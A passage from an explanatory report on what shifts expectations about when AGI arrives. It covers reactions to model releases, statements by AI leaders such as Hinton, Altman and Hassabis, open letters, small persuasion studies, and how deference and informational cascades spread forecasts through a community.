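The most systematic record of reactions to releases is *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, August 2026), which draws on 668,063 posts written between October 2022 and December 2025 on 20 Reddit forums about AI products. A language model identified which AI models each post mentioned and classified the author's attitude as positive, neutral or negative. To check the labels, three people rated 150 of the posts, and the model's labels matched the majority rating on 82% of them.

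The team then compared equal periods before and after each of 35 releases. The periods were as short as 25 days for DeepSeek and as long as 131 days for xAI, because some companies release models more often than others. For the releases discussed here, with Claude 4 standing for the arrival of Anthropic's coding agent, the results were:

| Release | Posts before | Posts after | Change in positive share (points) | Change in negative share (points) |
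|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 47 | 3,535 | +6.5 | +19.7 |
| o1 | 2,166 | 4,061 | +3.9 | −1.9 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 119 | 2,253 | −8.1 | +16.0 |
| o3 | 6,910 | 9,890 | +1.2 | −1.6 |
| Claude 4 | 1,058 | 3,128 | +5.3 | −10.5 |
| GPT-5 | 7,588 | 9,106 | −3.5 | +10.3 |

Sentiment shifted significantly around 17 of the 35 releases, compared with about two expected by chance. This comparison somewhat overstates the evidence because it treats every post as independent, when the same people post repeatedly and copy each other's complaints. The overall shift around o3 wasn't significant.

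The number of posts, a rough measure of attention, grew 19-fold after R1 but by less than half after o3, even though o3 was the release that had impressed the specialists. It grew 75-fold after ChatGPT, but a forum about ChatGPT would have had few posts before ChatGPT was released.

Rahimzadeh and colleagues measured sentiment, not timelines, and the two can easily move in opposite directions. The share of negative posts rose steeply after ChatGPT's release, while it was gaining its first millions of users. After R1, many of the complaints were about errors and downtime, because more people wanted to use the model than DeepSeek could serve. Someone who writes an angry post about failing to log in may well have concluded that AGI is closer than they thought. The posters are also unusual, since 68% of the posts come from two forums about OpenAI and its products. And because the study has no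 comparison group, it can't separate the effect of a release from the effects of other events in the same weeks. Claude 4.1, for example, got a worse reception than Claude 4 partly because of a bug that degraded one of its versions for several days.

### GPT-5 and the standard of comparison

GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and was about as good as past progress would predict. Wiblin reports that it falls in the middle of the recent trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines dozens of benchmarks into one number. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt judged that time horizons on software tasks had been on trend or somewhat above it that year, and took this as a sign that fairly fast progress would continue. Greenblatt expected models to reach a 50% time horizon of two weeks around the start of 2028. But much of the public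 thought GPT-5 was a flop, and Wiblin found that journalists and academics commonly believed it proved AI progress had more or less stopped.

Many Reddit users were angry for reasons that had little to do with the trend. In August, OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT, and people complained that they had lost a model they were attached to or that their ways of writing and coding with it no longer worked. They had learned something about OpenAI's product decisions but very little about when AGI would arrive. When GPT-5.1 followed, the negative share fell by 4.3 points.

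The name GPT-5 probably made the disappointment worse, because it led people to expect another leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. But OpenAI had already released much of the improvement since GPT-4 in models with other names, including o1 and o3. Users of o3 were comparing GPT-5 with a model released four months earlier, while its name suggested more than two years of progress. If OpenAI had called o3 "GPT-5", people might have seen the same models as a major advance followed by a modest upgrade.

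Releases with a new whole version number don't always disappoint, however. In the Reddit study, GPT-4, Claude 4 and Gemini 3.0 led to no significant rise in negative posts. A company's promises seem to matter at least as much as the number. When OpenAI presented GPT-4o, it demonstrated live voice conversation and video, which most users couldn't use yet. The share of posts about a gap between expectations and reality rose by 19.4 percentage points, the largest change Rahimzadeh and colleagues found in any topic.

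Disappointment can be a reasonable response to a model that is exactly on trend. Suppose Ana thinks AI progress is equally likely to be speeding up or staying on trend. She expects an on-trend GPT-5 with 20% probability if progress is speeding up and 80% if it isn't. When GPT-5 turns out to be on trend, her probability that progress is speeding up should drop from 50% to 20%, and her timeline should lengthen. Ben instead thinks progress is equally likely to be on trend or hitting a wall, and expects an on-trend GPT-5 with 80% probability in the first case and 20% in the second. His probability of a wall should also drop from 50% to 20%, so his timeline should shorten. Both have reasoned correctly, but it would be a mistake for either to conclude from an on-trend model that progress had stopped.

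### When an agent becomes worth using

A coding agent is a program in which an AI model writes, runs and corrects code with little supervision. After a limited preview, Anthropic made its agent, Claude Code, generally available along with Claude 4 in May 2025, and Reddit users received that release better than any other in the study. But most people still thought agents were too unreliable to be useful. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called them "slop" and expected them to take another decade to work. Two months later he tried the newest ones and wrote, "I've never felt this much behind as a programmer" (Wiblin, 2026, *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*). Tens of thousands of other programmers had similar experiences that December, mostly with Claude Code running on a new model, Claude Opus 4.5.

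The Epoch Capabilities Index had been rising quickly for over a year by then, but it didn't jump that winter. Wiblin's explanation is that agents had become just reliable enough at each step that handing over a well-specified task was quicker than doing it yourself. Suppose a task has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish 37% of these tasks. At 99.5% it will finish 61%, and at 99.9% it will finish 90%. Few programmers would bother with an agent that fails at two tasks out of three, but many would use one that fails at one in ten. Programmers' opinions can therefore change within weeks even though the models have been improving steadily for years.

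Wiblin was still finishing a video on why timelines had lengthened when opinion reversed. Published forecasts followed in the new year. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives new dates for an Automated Coder, an AI good enough at software engineering that an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for that work. Daniel Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

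Part of this shift came from measurements. METR had revised its time horizons, new models had continued the fast trend, and the two forecasters now thought that horizons were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months instead of every 5.5. But Kokotajlo had also lowered the 80% time horizon that an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much. Cutting the requirement to a third removes about 1.6 doublings, or roughly six months at a doubling time of four months. The Project's model is more complicated than this calculation, but his impression of Opus 4.6 may well account for a third of the shift, which was about a year and a half. Kokotajlo studies these systems for a living, so his impression deserves more weight than a casual user's, but it is much harder for an outsider to check than a doubling time.

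### Wide use as evidence

A product's popularity can be evidence, as well as its capability. ChatGPT's popularity surprised even the people who made it. Kahn reports that early testers hadn't known what to talk to it about, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wasn't sure that releasing it would work. Sam Altman, the chief executive, would have expected about a tenth of the hype. Someone who knew every benchmark score of GPT-3.5 in October 2022 would still have learned that winter that millions of people wanted such a model once they could simply talk to it.

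A popular product also brings in money, which can speed up AI progress. OpenAI was on course for less than $30 million of revenue in 2022 and, with ChatGPT attracting customers, was forecasting $1 billion for 2024. Wiblin argues that growing revenue keeps investors willing to pay for more chips and helps companies fund research. Anyone who thinks timelines depend on computing power should therefore shorten theirs somewhat when a product sells unexpectedly well, even if it has no new abilities.

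In 2025, AI companies' sales were a bigger surprise than their models' benchmark scores. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports 421 respondents to the AI Digest's survey for that year. Epoch AI notes that they had fairly short timelines and came mostly through the Digest's newsletter and X posts. By Wiblin's account, their benchmark forecasts were about right on average. But they expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, and it reached $30 billion. If forecasts should change in response to surprises, the revenue figures gave these respondents more reason to revise theirs than the benchmark scores did.

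How much a forecaster should conclude from a product's wide use depends on the kind of use and the milestone being forecast. Trying a free chatbot takes a minute, and many people do it because their friends have. Paying for a tool month after month is better evidence that it is useful. Claude Code, for example, was earning at a rate of over $2.5 billion a year by February 2026, nine months after its release. Heavy use bears directly on forecasts of how soon AI will do half of all office work. But because a tool can be worth billions and still be unable to run a shop, heavy use bears only indirectly, mostly through investment, on forecasts of when machines will be able to do every task better than people.

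The same standard has to apply when a product is less useful than it looks. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said that in 2025 models were becoming impressive as fast as people with short timelines had predicted, but becoming useful only at the slower rate predicted by people with long timelines. Many people lengthened their timelines that year, partly because AI had changed so few workplaces. By the same reasoning, they should have shortened their timelines again when programmers began handing over their work to AI.

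## How much do public statements by AI leaders and researchers move expectations?

Listeners can't test a forecast the way they can test a chatbot, so when the head of an AI company says that AGI is three years away, they have to judge the speaker as well as the claim. Speakers do change some minds. After a roughly hour-long event at Harvard in March 2026, a third of survey respondents rated the danger from AI higher than they had beforehand. But nobody has isolated the effect of a single statement on a whole community's timelines.

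### What a listener can infer

A statement may contain private information, such as results from a model that the company hasn't released. It may be a judgement about evidence that everyone can see, which is useful if the speaker judges well. Or the speaker may be trying to influence investors, recruits or governments. Most statements mix these, so a listener has to ask how likely the speaker would be to say the same thing if it were false.

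Suppose a listener, Clara, thinks there is a 20% chance that a company has strong private evidence of AGI within three years. She thinks its chief executive is 90% likely to announce a near date if the company has this evidence and, because near dates attract money, 60% likely to do so even if it doesn't. An announcement should raise her estimate that the company has the evidence only from 20% to 27%. If the chief executive declines to name a near date, she should lower it to 6%. She learns more from the silence because she thought an announcement was likely either way.

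A costly signal is a statement that would hurt the speaker if it turned out to be false. Suppose the chief executive also promises to resign if AGI hasn't arrived in three years, and Clara thinks the probability of such a promise is 50% if the executive has the evidence and 5% otherwise. Her probability that the executive has it should rise from 20% to 71%. Real forecasts rarely come with such a promise, but a speaker who names a year and defines the milestone runs a greater risk of looking foolish later than one who says "soon."

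The cost only shows that the speaker believes the forecast. People can give up a career over a prediction and still be wrong.

### Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped make modern AI possible, announced on 1 May 2023 that he had resigned from Google. He wanted to discuss AI safety without worrying about Google's business, and said, "As long as I'm paid by Google, I can't do that" (Taylor (2023), in *'The Godfather of A.I.' warns of 'nightmare scenario'*). He had once thought that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away, or even further. According to *A brief collection of Hinton's recent comments on AGI risk*, he wrote on 3 May that he now predicted 5 to 20 years, "but without much confidence".

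Giving up a job signals more conviction than giving an interview, but Hinton probably gave up less than the headlines implied. He was 75, and told MIT Technology Review that it was time to retire anyway. He had also been able to share a short forecast while still at Google. On 25 March, he told CBS that general-purpose AI might be 20 years away or less, and that he wouldn't completely rule out five. Anyone who had seen that interview had little reason to change their timeline in May. The resignation made his worry more believable, and brought the forecast to many people who had missed it in March.

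Hinton's reasons were also mostly public. GPT-4, a competitor's product, impressed him by solving a small puzzle about house paint that he hadn't expected it to solve. He argued that digital models learn better than brains in one respect, because thousands of copies can study different data and share what they learn. Other researchers could check this argument. They could also reasonably give weight to someone with Hinton's experience changing his mind, but he wasn't revealing a secret about Google's models.

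### What signatures show

On 22 March 2023, eight days after the release of GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on AI labs to pause the training of more powerful systems for at least six months. It lists 31,810 signatures, though signing took a minute and carried no obligation. The letter gives no date for AGI.

Struckman and Kupiec (2023), in *Why They're Worried*, asked early signatories why they had signed the letter. They emailed 143 people, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 of the signatories. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause, and a large majority didn't share the letter's apocalyptic fears. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line". Most wanted to get the attention of developers, regulators or the public. People with reservations may have been especially keen to explain themselves,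 so the sample probably exaggerates the disagreement. Still, a signature was poor evidence that someone expected short timelines. Hinton's missing signature was also poor evidence of his views, since he was worried about AI taking control but didn't sign because he thought researchers in China would carry on if Americans stopped.

The Center for AI Safety published a much shorter statement that May. In one sentence, the signatories called on the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Since there was only one sentence to agree with, a signature was better evidence of what the signer thought. Hinton signed this one, and so did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

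The Center wrote in the introduction to its *Statement on AI Risk* that people could find it difficult to voice such concerns, and that it wanted to "create common knowledge" of how many experts shared them. A researcher who had kept quiet could now read the list of names, and knew that colleagues could read it too. Connor Leahy, who runs an AI company, told ABC News that the statement showed it was "common knowledge" that the threats were real. But the list could only make the signatories' concern common knowledge, and could not establish that their concern was justified.

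Readers also couldn't tell from the statement when its signers expected AGI, because someone who expected it in 2070 could sign without hesitation. Treating the chief executives' signatures as a sign of shorter timelines means guessing at their motives, by assuming that such busy people wouldn't bother with a danger fifty years away. It is also hard to judge how much the company heads risked by signing. Warning that your own product might kill everyone seems to go against your interests, but it also advertises how powerful the product could become, and the statement didn't oblige any company to change its plans.

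### What company leaders know and what they gain

Company leaders are more likely than outside forecasters to have private information about when AGI will arrive. They see test results months before the public does, and they know how much computing power they have ordered and which research ideas are working. But they also benefit when people expect short timelines, because that makes their companies look more valuable, attracts ambitious recruits and gives governments a reason to listen to them. The same statement can reflect both private information and self-interest.

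Sam Altman wrote in a blog post on 5 January 2025 that OpenAI was now "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". OpenAI had announced its o3 model sixteen days earlier, so he may well have had results in mind that outsiders hadn't seen. But VentureBeat (2025) points out that he gave no date for AGI. The nearest he came was to suggest that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year. The phrase "as we have traditionally understood it" was also ambiguous. Time gives OpenAI's historical definition as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, while VentureBeat quotes the looser "generally smarter than humans".

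About two weeks later, some fans had interpreted teasers by OpenAI employees as a sign that the company already had AGI. Fortune (2025) reports that Altman told them to cut their expectations by a factor of 100. His warning was easier to believe than the blog post, since OpenAI had little to gain from dampening the excitement.

Anthropic named dates, but more firmly in some places than in others. In January 2025, according to Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that in two or three years AI would outperform nearly everyone at nearly everything. In March the company sent policy recommendations to the White House. In a summary on its website, Anthropic wrote that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027", and defined such systems as matching Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines. In the submission itself,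 Anthropic (2025) wrote only that they "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". This second wording was much safer to publish, because it would still be correct if powerful AI arrived in 2035. A reader could also mistake the early end of Anthropic's forecast for its median.

One way to correct for a leader's bias is to look at how their forecast changes. If Amodei always names dates two years too early because early dates help Anthropic, the bias cancels out when his new forecast is compared with his old one. A revision against the speaker's interest, such as a move to a later date, deserves extra weight. This method fails if the incentive changes, for instance because the company is about to raise money or wants a particular law.

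Andrej Karpathy, a programmer who had helped found OpenAI, no longer worked there in October 2025, so he had less of a commercial stake when he said that agents would need about another decade to work properly. His remark was more surprising, and so more informative, than the same remark from a habitual sceptic, because he had spent his career building AI. But he was judging products that anyone could try, and he changed his mind within two months. It is hard to tell how many people he persuaded, because timelines had already been lengthening for most of the year.

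### Demis Hassabis's changing dates

Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has spoken about AGI so often that his statements form a rough series:

| When | Forecast for AGI | Dates this implies |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 5 to 10 years away | Late 2030 to late 2035 |
| January 2026 | 5 to 10 years away | 2031 to 2036 |
| April 2026 | "Very good chance" within 5 years | By spring 2031 |
| May 2026 | Around 2030, possibly 2029 | 2029 or 2030 |
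| October 2026 | 2 to 3 years away | Late 2028 to late 2029 |

Hassabis's first and last ranges don't overlap, and the midpoint moved about four years earlier in ten months. The steps in between are less clear. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions* reports the April forecast, which he described as on track with DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg's 2010 prediction that AGI would take twenty years. In October he told the Wall Street Journal, "I'm updating nearer and nearer", according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). The Journal compared his new forecast with an earlier one of three to five years, so its readers saw a smaller revision than people who remembered his December forecast.

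A looser definition of AGI, which could make it appear closer, probably doesn't explain much here. *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (Marcus, 2026) quotes Hassabis's January definition, which required physical skill and every human cognitive ability, including the ability to invent a theory like general relativity. Hassabis also objected then to people using AGI as "a marketing term". In October he still required a system that could derive general relativity from what people knew in 1911, although the Free Press Journal's account of his definition leaves out physical skill. Marcus, a longtime critic of AI forecasts, prefers the January dates and thinks AGI won't arrive this decade.

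Hassabis has been unusually open about trying to influence people. At Google's developer conference in May 2026, he said that humanity was in the "foothills of the singularity". He then told Axios (*DeepMind CEO*, 2026) that he had chosen terms that were "a little bit provocative", partly to get governments, economists and the public to prepare. That is a good reason to discount the phrase, but a weaker one to discount the date of 2030, which he had more or less given in April while also calling AI "a bit overhyped" in the short run. The October forecast is also hard to explain as a simple campaign for regulation, since he argued in the same interview that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation".

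Forecasters would learn more from his technical reasons than from his dates. In December, he guessed that AGI would need one or two more breakthroughs as big as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models (Axios, *Transformative AI is coming, and so are the risks*, 2025). In April, he listed continuous learning, long-term planning and better memory among the advances still missing. He has since pointed to the progress of agents. If he said which of the missing advances DeepMind now had, other researchers could judge how much closer AGI was without having to take his word for it.

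### What can be measured

The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in AI Impacts' surveys moved twelve or thirteen years earlier, depending on rounding, between the summer of 2022 and October 2023. The pause letter, Hinton's resignation and the statement on extinction all fell within that period, but so did the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and no one can say how much of the shift each caused. More frequent surveys would help only a little, because leaders tend to speak when they have something to show. For example, Altman's post followed o3, and Hassabis spoke of the singularity at a product event. The effect of these statements on the timelines of researchers, investors or the public is therefore unknown.

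The effect of public statements is easier to study in small audiences. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people at a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience had 13 minutes for questions.

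Before and after the event, attendees chose one of seven ranges for the probability of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from AI, assuming that companies carry on largely unimpeded. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both surveys. Of these, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 didn't change it. The median rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, but this overstates the effect because the median could only move by a whole range. The mean, calculated from the midpoints of the ranges, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

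People who knew less about the subject beforehand moved more:

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Mean change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

This is consistent with newcomers hearing the arguments for the first time. The result for experts is very weak because it depends on two people. Attendees also rated their own familiarity only after the event, which may have changed how much they thought they had known.

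The study has no comparison group, and the speaker is one of its two authors. Attendees had chosen to come to a talk with an alarming title, and even before it began, their median estimate was ten times the 5% AI researchers gave in answer to a similar question in 2023. Some may have felt they were supposed to give a higher number afterwards. Nobody checked whether the change lasted until the following week. Most importantly, the survey measured how dangerous attendees thought AI would be, not when they expected it to arrive. Someone could leave more worried because Soares had convinced them AI would be hard to control, while still expecting it in the same year.

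Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, ran a randomized test on 111 people who knew more about AI, most of them academic researchers. Each read one of four passages, including an excerpt from *Situational Awareness*, in which the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that AGI could be very near. The comparison passage was a WIRED article about AI that didn't mention AGI or extinction. Participants rated nine statements before and after reading. One statement was that AGI is "too far away to be worth worrying about", and 42% agreed with it before reading.

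Their answers moved slightly toward more concern, but the change was too small to rule out chance. Aschenbrenner's excerpt had much the same effect as the WIRED article. This fits the small changes among the better-informed part of the Harvard audience. But only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per passage, so Field could have missed anything short of a large effect. Each passage also took less than five minutes to read, so the experiment imitates coming across an argument in the news fairly well, but not hearing it from colleagues for months.

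## How do forecasts spread from a few people to a whole community?

Hearing colleagues repeat a forecast for months may be more persuasive than reading it once, but the colleagues may all have got it from the same person. Clarke (2022) raised this worry in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, posted on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists. Clarke suspected that few people who quote a timeline have worked it out for themselves, and that everyone's knowledge of the subject comes from "the same (e.g.) ten people". If listeners count each repetition as new evidence, they will become too sure of their forecasts, and the community may think the question is more or less settled.

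Suppose Dana gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2035, and then five colleagues tell her they expect it by then. She thinks an independent forecast like theirs is twice as likely if AGI will arrive by 2035 as if it won't. If all five worked it out separately, her odds should double five times, from 1:4 to 8:1, which is a probability of 89%. If all five are repeating one blogger, her odds should double only once, to 1:2, or 33%, even though she hears the same five statements.

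A commenter on Clarke's post described a real chain of this kind. In 2018, more than a dozen people told the commenter that AI was about to reach a certain threshold. When asked why, they said that smart people they trusted were saying so, and some of those people traced the forecast back to Demis Hassabis. The forecast came true about a year later. The dozen people were right to trust Hassabis, but anyone who counted their statements as separate forecasts would have been far too confident.

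### Whom people say they defer to

Clarke followed up the post with a survey, reported in *Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke, 2023). In October 2022, 91 users of the EA Forum and LessWrong, a related forum about reasoning and AI, named the people they deferred to most, second-most and third-most. The two most common answers were the respondents themselves and Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, who had estimated when AI would arrive by comparing computers with the brain. Each came up at least twice as often as any other answer. The next most common answers were Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky, who all write about the risks of AI.

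These results partly support Clarke's worry. Many respondents said they relied on their own judgement, but when they relied on someone else, they usually chose one of a handful of people. Even those few weren't fully independent. Clarke put Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky in one cluster because their views rested on similar assumptions or arguments.

The respondents were volunteers, and they weren't asked how much weight they gave each person. The survey predates ChatGPT, so the names may have changed since. The answer "myself" is particularly hard to interpret. Another commenter on the 2022 post pointed out that someone who hears a forecast along with technical reasons may think they are judging the reasons when they are really trusting the speaker. Clarke admitted to often doing this. Having your own view also sounds more impressive than copying someone else's, so the survey probably understates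 how much people defer.

### How a cascade starts

People can end up copying each other even if they all reason perfectly. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch showed this in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992), using a model in which people face the same decision one after another. An informational cascade begins when earlier choices make it best for the next person to copy them, regardless of that person's own information.

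Suppose engineers decide one after another whether to leave their jobs to work on AI safety, and leaving is worthwhile only if AGI is near. Before anyone sees evidence, "near" and "far" are equally likely. Each engineer has one private piece of evidence, which points to the right answer 70% of the time, and can see earlier engineers' choices but not their evidence. An engineer who finds the evidence evenly balanced tosses a coin.

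The first engineer simply follows their own evidence, so the second can tell from that choice what it was. If the second engineer's evidence agrees, they choose the same. If it conflicts, the two pieces cancel out and the second engineer tosses a coin. If AGI really is near, the possibilities are:

| First engineer's evidence | Second engineer's evidence | Chance | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
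| Near | Near | 49% | Both leave |
| Near | Far | 21% | Both leave (10.5%) or they split (10.5%) |
| Far | Near | 21% | Both stay (10.5%) or they split (10.5%) |
| Far | Far | 9% | Both stay |

Both engineers therefore leave with probability 0.595, both stay with probability 0.195, and they split with probability 0.21.

Suppose the third engineer sees that the first two engineers have left. Their both leaving is about three times as likely if AGI is near as if it is far, so the probability that it is near is now 75%. If the third engineer's own evidence points to "far", the probability falls only to 57%, and leaving is still the better choice. Because the third engineer will leave either way, the fourth learns nothing from that decision and faces the same situation. The fourth therefore leaves too, as does everyone after that. In the same way, everyone stays if the first two stay.

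If the first two engineers make opposite choices, those choices cancel out and the third engineer is in the same position as the first. The chance that this happens with five pairs in a row, so that no cascade has begun after ten engineers, is 0.21 to the fifth power, or about 0.04%.

AGI is near in this example, so a cascade of staying is a mistake, and about a quarter of all cascades (0.195 out of 0.79) go that way. The engineers choose correctly 75% of the time, compared with 70% if each had decided alone. If just eleven of them had shown each other their evidence and followed the majority, they would have been right 92% of the time.

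The first person to decide can strongly influence everyone who follows. If the engineer with the best evidence goes first, the second does better by copying the first than by using their own evidence, and a cascade starts immediately. Bikhchandani and colleagues found that everyone from the third person on would be better off if the first were slightly less well informed than the rest, because the second would then use their own evidence.

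A cascade is also easy to break, because it rests on little evidence. Suppose that after a thousand engineers have left, a public report that is right 65% of the time indicates that AGI is far off. The probability that AGI is near drops from 75% to 62%, and the next engineer will stay if their own evidence also points to "far". The report is less reliable than any single engineer's evidence, but it is enough to make people use their own evidence again.

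### Why double counting fits timelines better

The engineers lose information because they see only whether others leave or stay. If they stated probabilities instead, a second engineer whose evidence conflicted with the first's would say "50%", and the third could work out what both had seen. Bikhchandani and colleagues acknowledge this limit in a footnote, citing the economist In Ho Lee's result that behaviour generally converges on the correct action when people can choose from a continuous range of actions.

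People who discuss AI timelines often give probabilities and reasons, and they can revise both later. A strict cascade is therefore unlikely in a forum discussion about the date of AGI. It is more plausible when others see only a yes-or-no decision, such as whether someone changed careers or signed an open letter.

A cascade also wouldn't produce the overconfidence that Clarke feared. The engineers know that most earlier choices gave them no new information, so they still put the probability at 75% even after a thousand people have left. Overconfidence arises when listeners can't tell how much the forecasts they hear depend on each other.

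Suppose five forecasters start from Dana's 20%, and each has a separate piece of evidence that doubles the odds of AGI by 2035. If they each report a forecast based only on their own evidence, they all say 33%, and Dana can combine the five answers into 89%. If they instead speak in turn, and each takes account of everyone who spoke earlier, they say 33%, 50%, 67%, 80% and 89%. Dana should then adopt the last answer, which already includes all the evidence. If she treats the five answers as independent, she will get 99.99%, having counted the first forecaster's evidence five times.

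Clarke's survey doesn't show how often people make this mistake, and the other evidence that they make it with timelines is mostly anecdotal. But deference alone can make a shift look broader than it is. If fifty people defer to Kokotajlo and he revises his forecast, as he did in early 2026, a survey would record fifty-one people changing their minds, although only one had reconsidered the evidence.

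### Experiments on seeing other people's estimates

Nobody yet knows the date of AGI, so experiments on how people copy each other's estimates use questions with known answers. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked them about geography and crime, such as how many murders Switzerland had registered in 2006. The students answered each question five times and earned money for accurate estimates. Between rounds, they saw the group's average, everyone's individual estimates, or nothing.

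When students could see other people's estimates, their answers moved much closer together, but the group's combined estimate didn't become significantly more accurate. The true answer was more often near the edge of the group's range or outside it, yet the students became more confident.

This doesn't mean that copying did the students no good. The squared error of a group's mean equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their estimates. Suppose three people forecast AGI, and it eventually arrives in 2040:

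| | Forecasts | Mean | Average squared error | Variance | Squared error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before talking | 2030, 2036, 2048 | 2038 | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| After talking | 2036, 2038, 2040 | 2038 | 6.7 | 2.7 | 4 |

The group's mean is no better than before, but its members are much closer to the truth on average. Becker (2018), in *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, reports that Simon Farrell found the same kind of individual improvement when he reanalysed the Zurich data. But anyone who reads the three forecasts afterwards may wrongly take their closeness as a sign of certainty. If AGI arrived in 2046, the date would be within the group's original range but six years outside the new one. In their reply to Farrell, Rauhut, Lorenz and colleagues (2011) warned of "collective tunnel vision".

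The Zurich result on group accuracy was also unexpected. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2015) cites earlier research in which people gave better estimates after seeing statistics or arguments from others. Becker argues that the Zurich experiment was too small to detect an improvement.

In *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) ran a much larger experiment with 1,360 people. They put most of the participants into networks of 40 and asked them, for instance, to guess the calories in a plate of food. After giving a first estimate, each person had two chances to revise it, each time after seeing the average estimate of the people they were connected to. Everyone had the same number of connections in the decentralised networks, while one person had far more than the rest in the centralised ones.

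In the decentralised networks, the spread of estimates fell by 43%, but accuracy improved. According to Becker, the average individual error fell by 23%, the error of the group's median by 12% and the error of its mean by 10%. The mean improved because people who were further from the truth tended to revise more, so the more accurate people pulled the group toward them. In centralised networks, the group became more accurate if the central person's first estimate pulled it toward the truth, and less accurate if it pulled the other way.

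Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, found that whether decentralised discussion works better depends on the question. They reanalyzed four experiments with a total of 2,885 people. When a few people's first estimates were far too high, groups did better if some members had more influence than others. A few wild guesses can badly skew a plain average, but a single influential person is unlikely to have made one of them.

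AI timeline forecasts have this kind of long tail. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, a few enormous answers pulled the mean far above the median. But the median limits the effect of extreme guesses, so anyone who uses it has less need of an influential person to keep the group's forecast steady.

There are other reasons to be careful about applying these experiments to timelines. People who guessed calories well also revised their guesses less, but a forecaster who refuses to move their AGI date may just be stubborn. The 2022 survey suggests that discussion of timelines was fairly centralised, with Cotra near the centre. If so, the accuracy of that discussion depended heavily on hers.

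### Whether to defer, and what to report

The case for deference is that most people can't spend months studying AI progress, and ignoring those who have would throw away good information. In the decentralised networks, people who saw others' estimates ended up closer to the truth on average, even though nobody gave them any reasons.

People who defer to experts still have to choose which ones. In the spring of 2026, someone who deferred to Hassabis would have expected AGI at least about twenty years sooner than someone who deferred to the median expert on the LEAP panel. Nobody has a track record of predicting the arrival of AGI, because it can arrive only once and most forecasters think it hasn't yet.

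Experts may also be unrepresentative of the people who could judge the question well. Someone who thought AGI was centuries away would probably not make a career of forecasting it. A commenter under Clarke's first post compared this with the philosophy of religion, where about 70% of specialists accept or lean toward theism, while 16% of philosophers overall do. The specialists may know the arguments better, but many probably chose the subject because they already believed in a god.

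A person who copies an expert's date without the reasons for it also can't tell which news should change it, so they have to wait for the expert to revise it. Reacting against someone's forecast can be just as careless as deferring to it. Another commenter suggested that when a critic like Gary Marcus says today's methods can't produce AGI, people who dislike his views may become even more convinced that it is coming soon.

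The arguments for stating your own view mostly concern what to tell other people, so you can accept them and still defer when you make decisions. Dana's five forecasters can each use the group's 89% to plan their careers and still report the 33% that their own evidence supports. Each report is less accurate on its own, but listeners can combine the five without counting the same evidence twice.

In a footnote in *broad timelines*, one forecaster says they usually state probabilities close to their own view to avoid "deference cascades". Taking other people's views into account would make the forecast more spread out, with a later median but also a higher chance of very short timelines. The forecaster concedes that their own view is hard to separate from other people's, because it came partly from talking to many different people.

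Clarke thinks people without the time to form their own view can keep deferring, and asks only that they say whom they defer to instead of just announcing "median 2040". If all five of Dana's colleagues had named the same blogger, she would have known to stop at 33%.

### Asking the same few AI models

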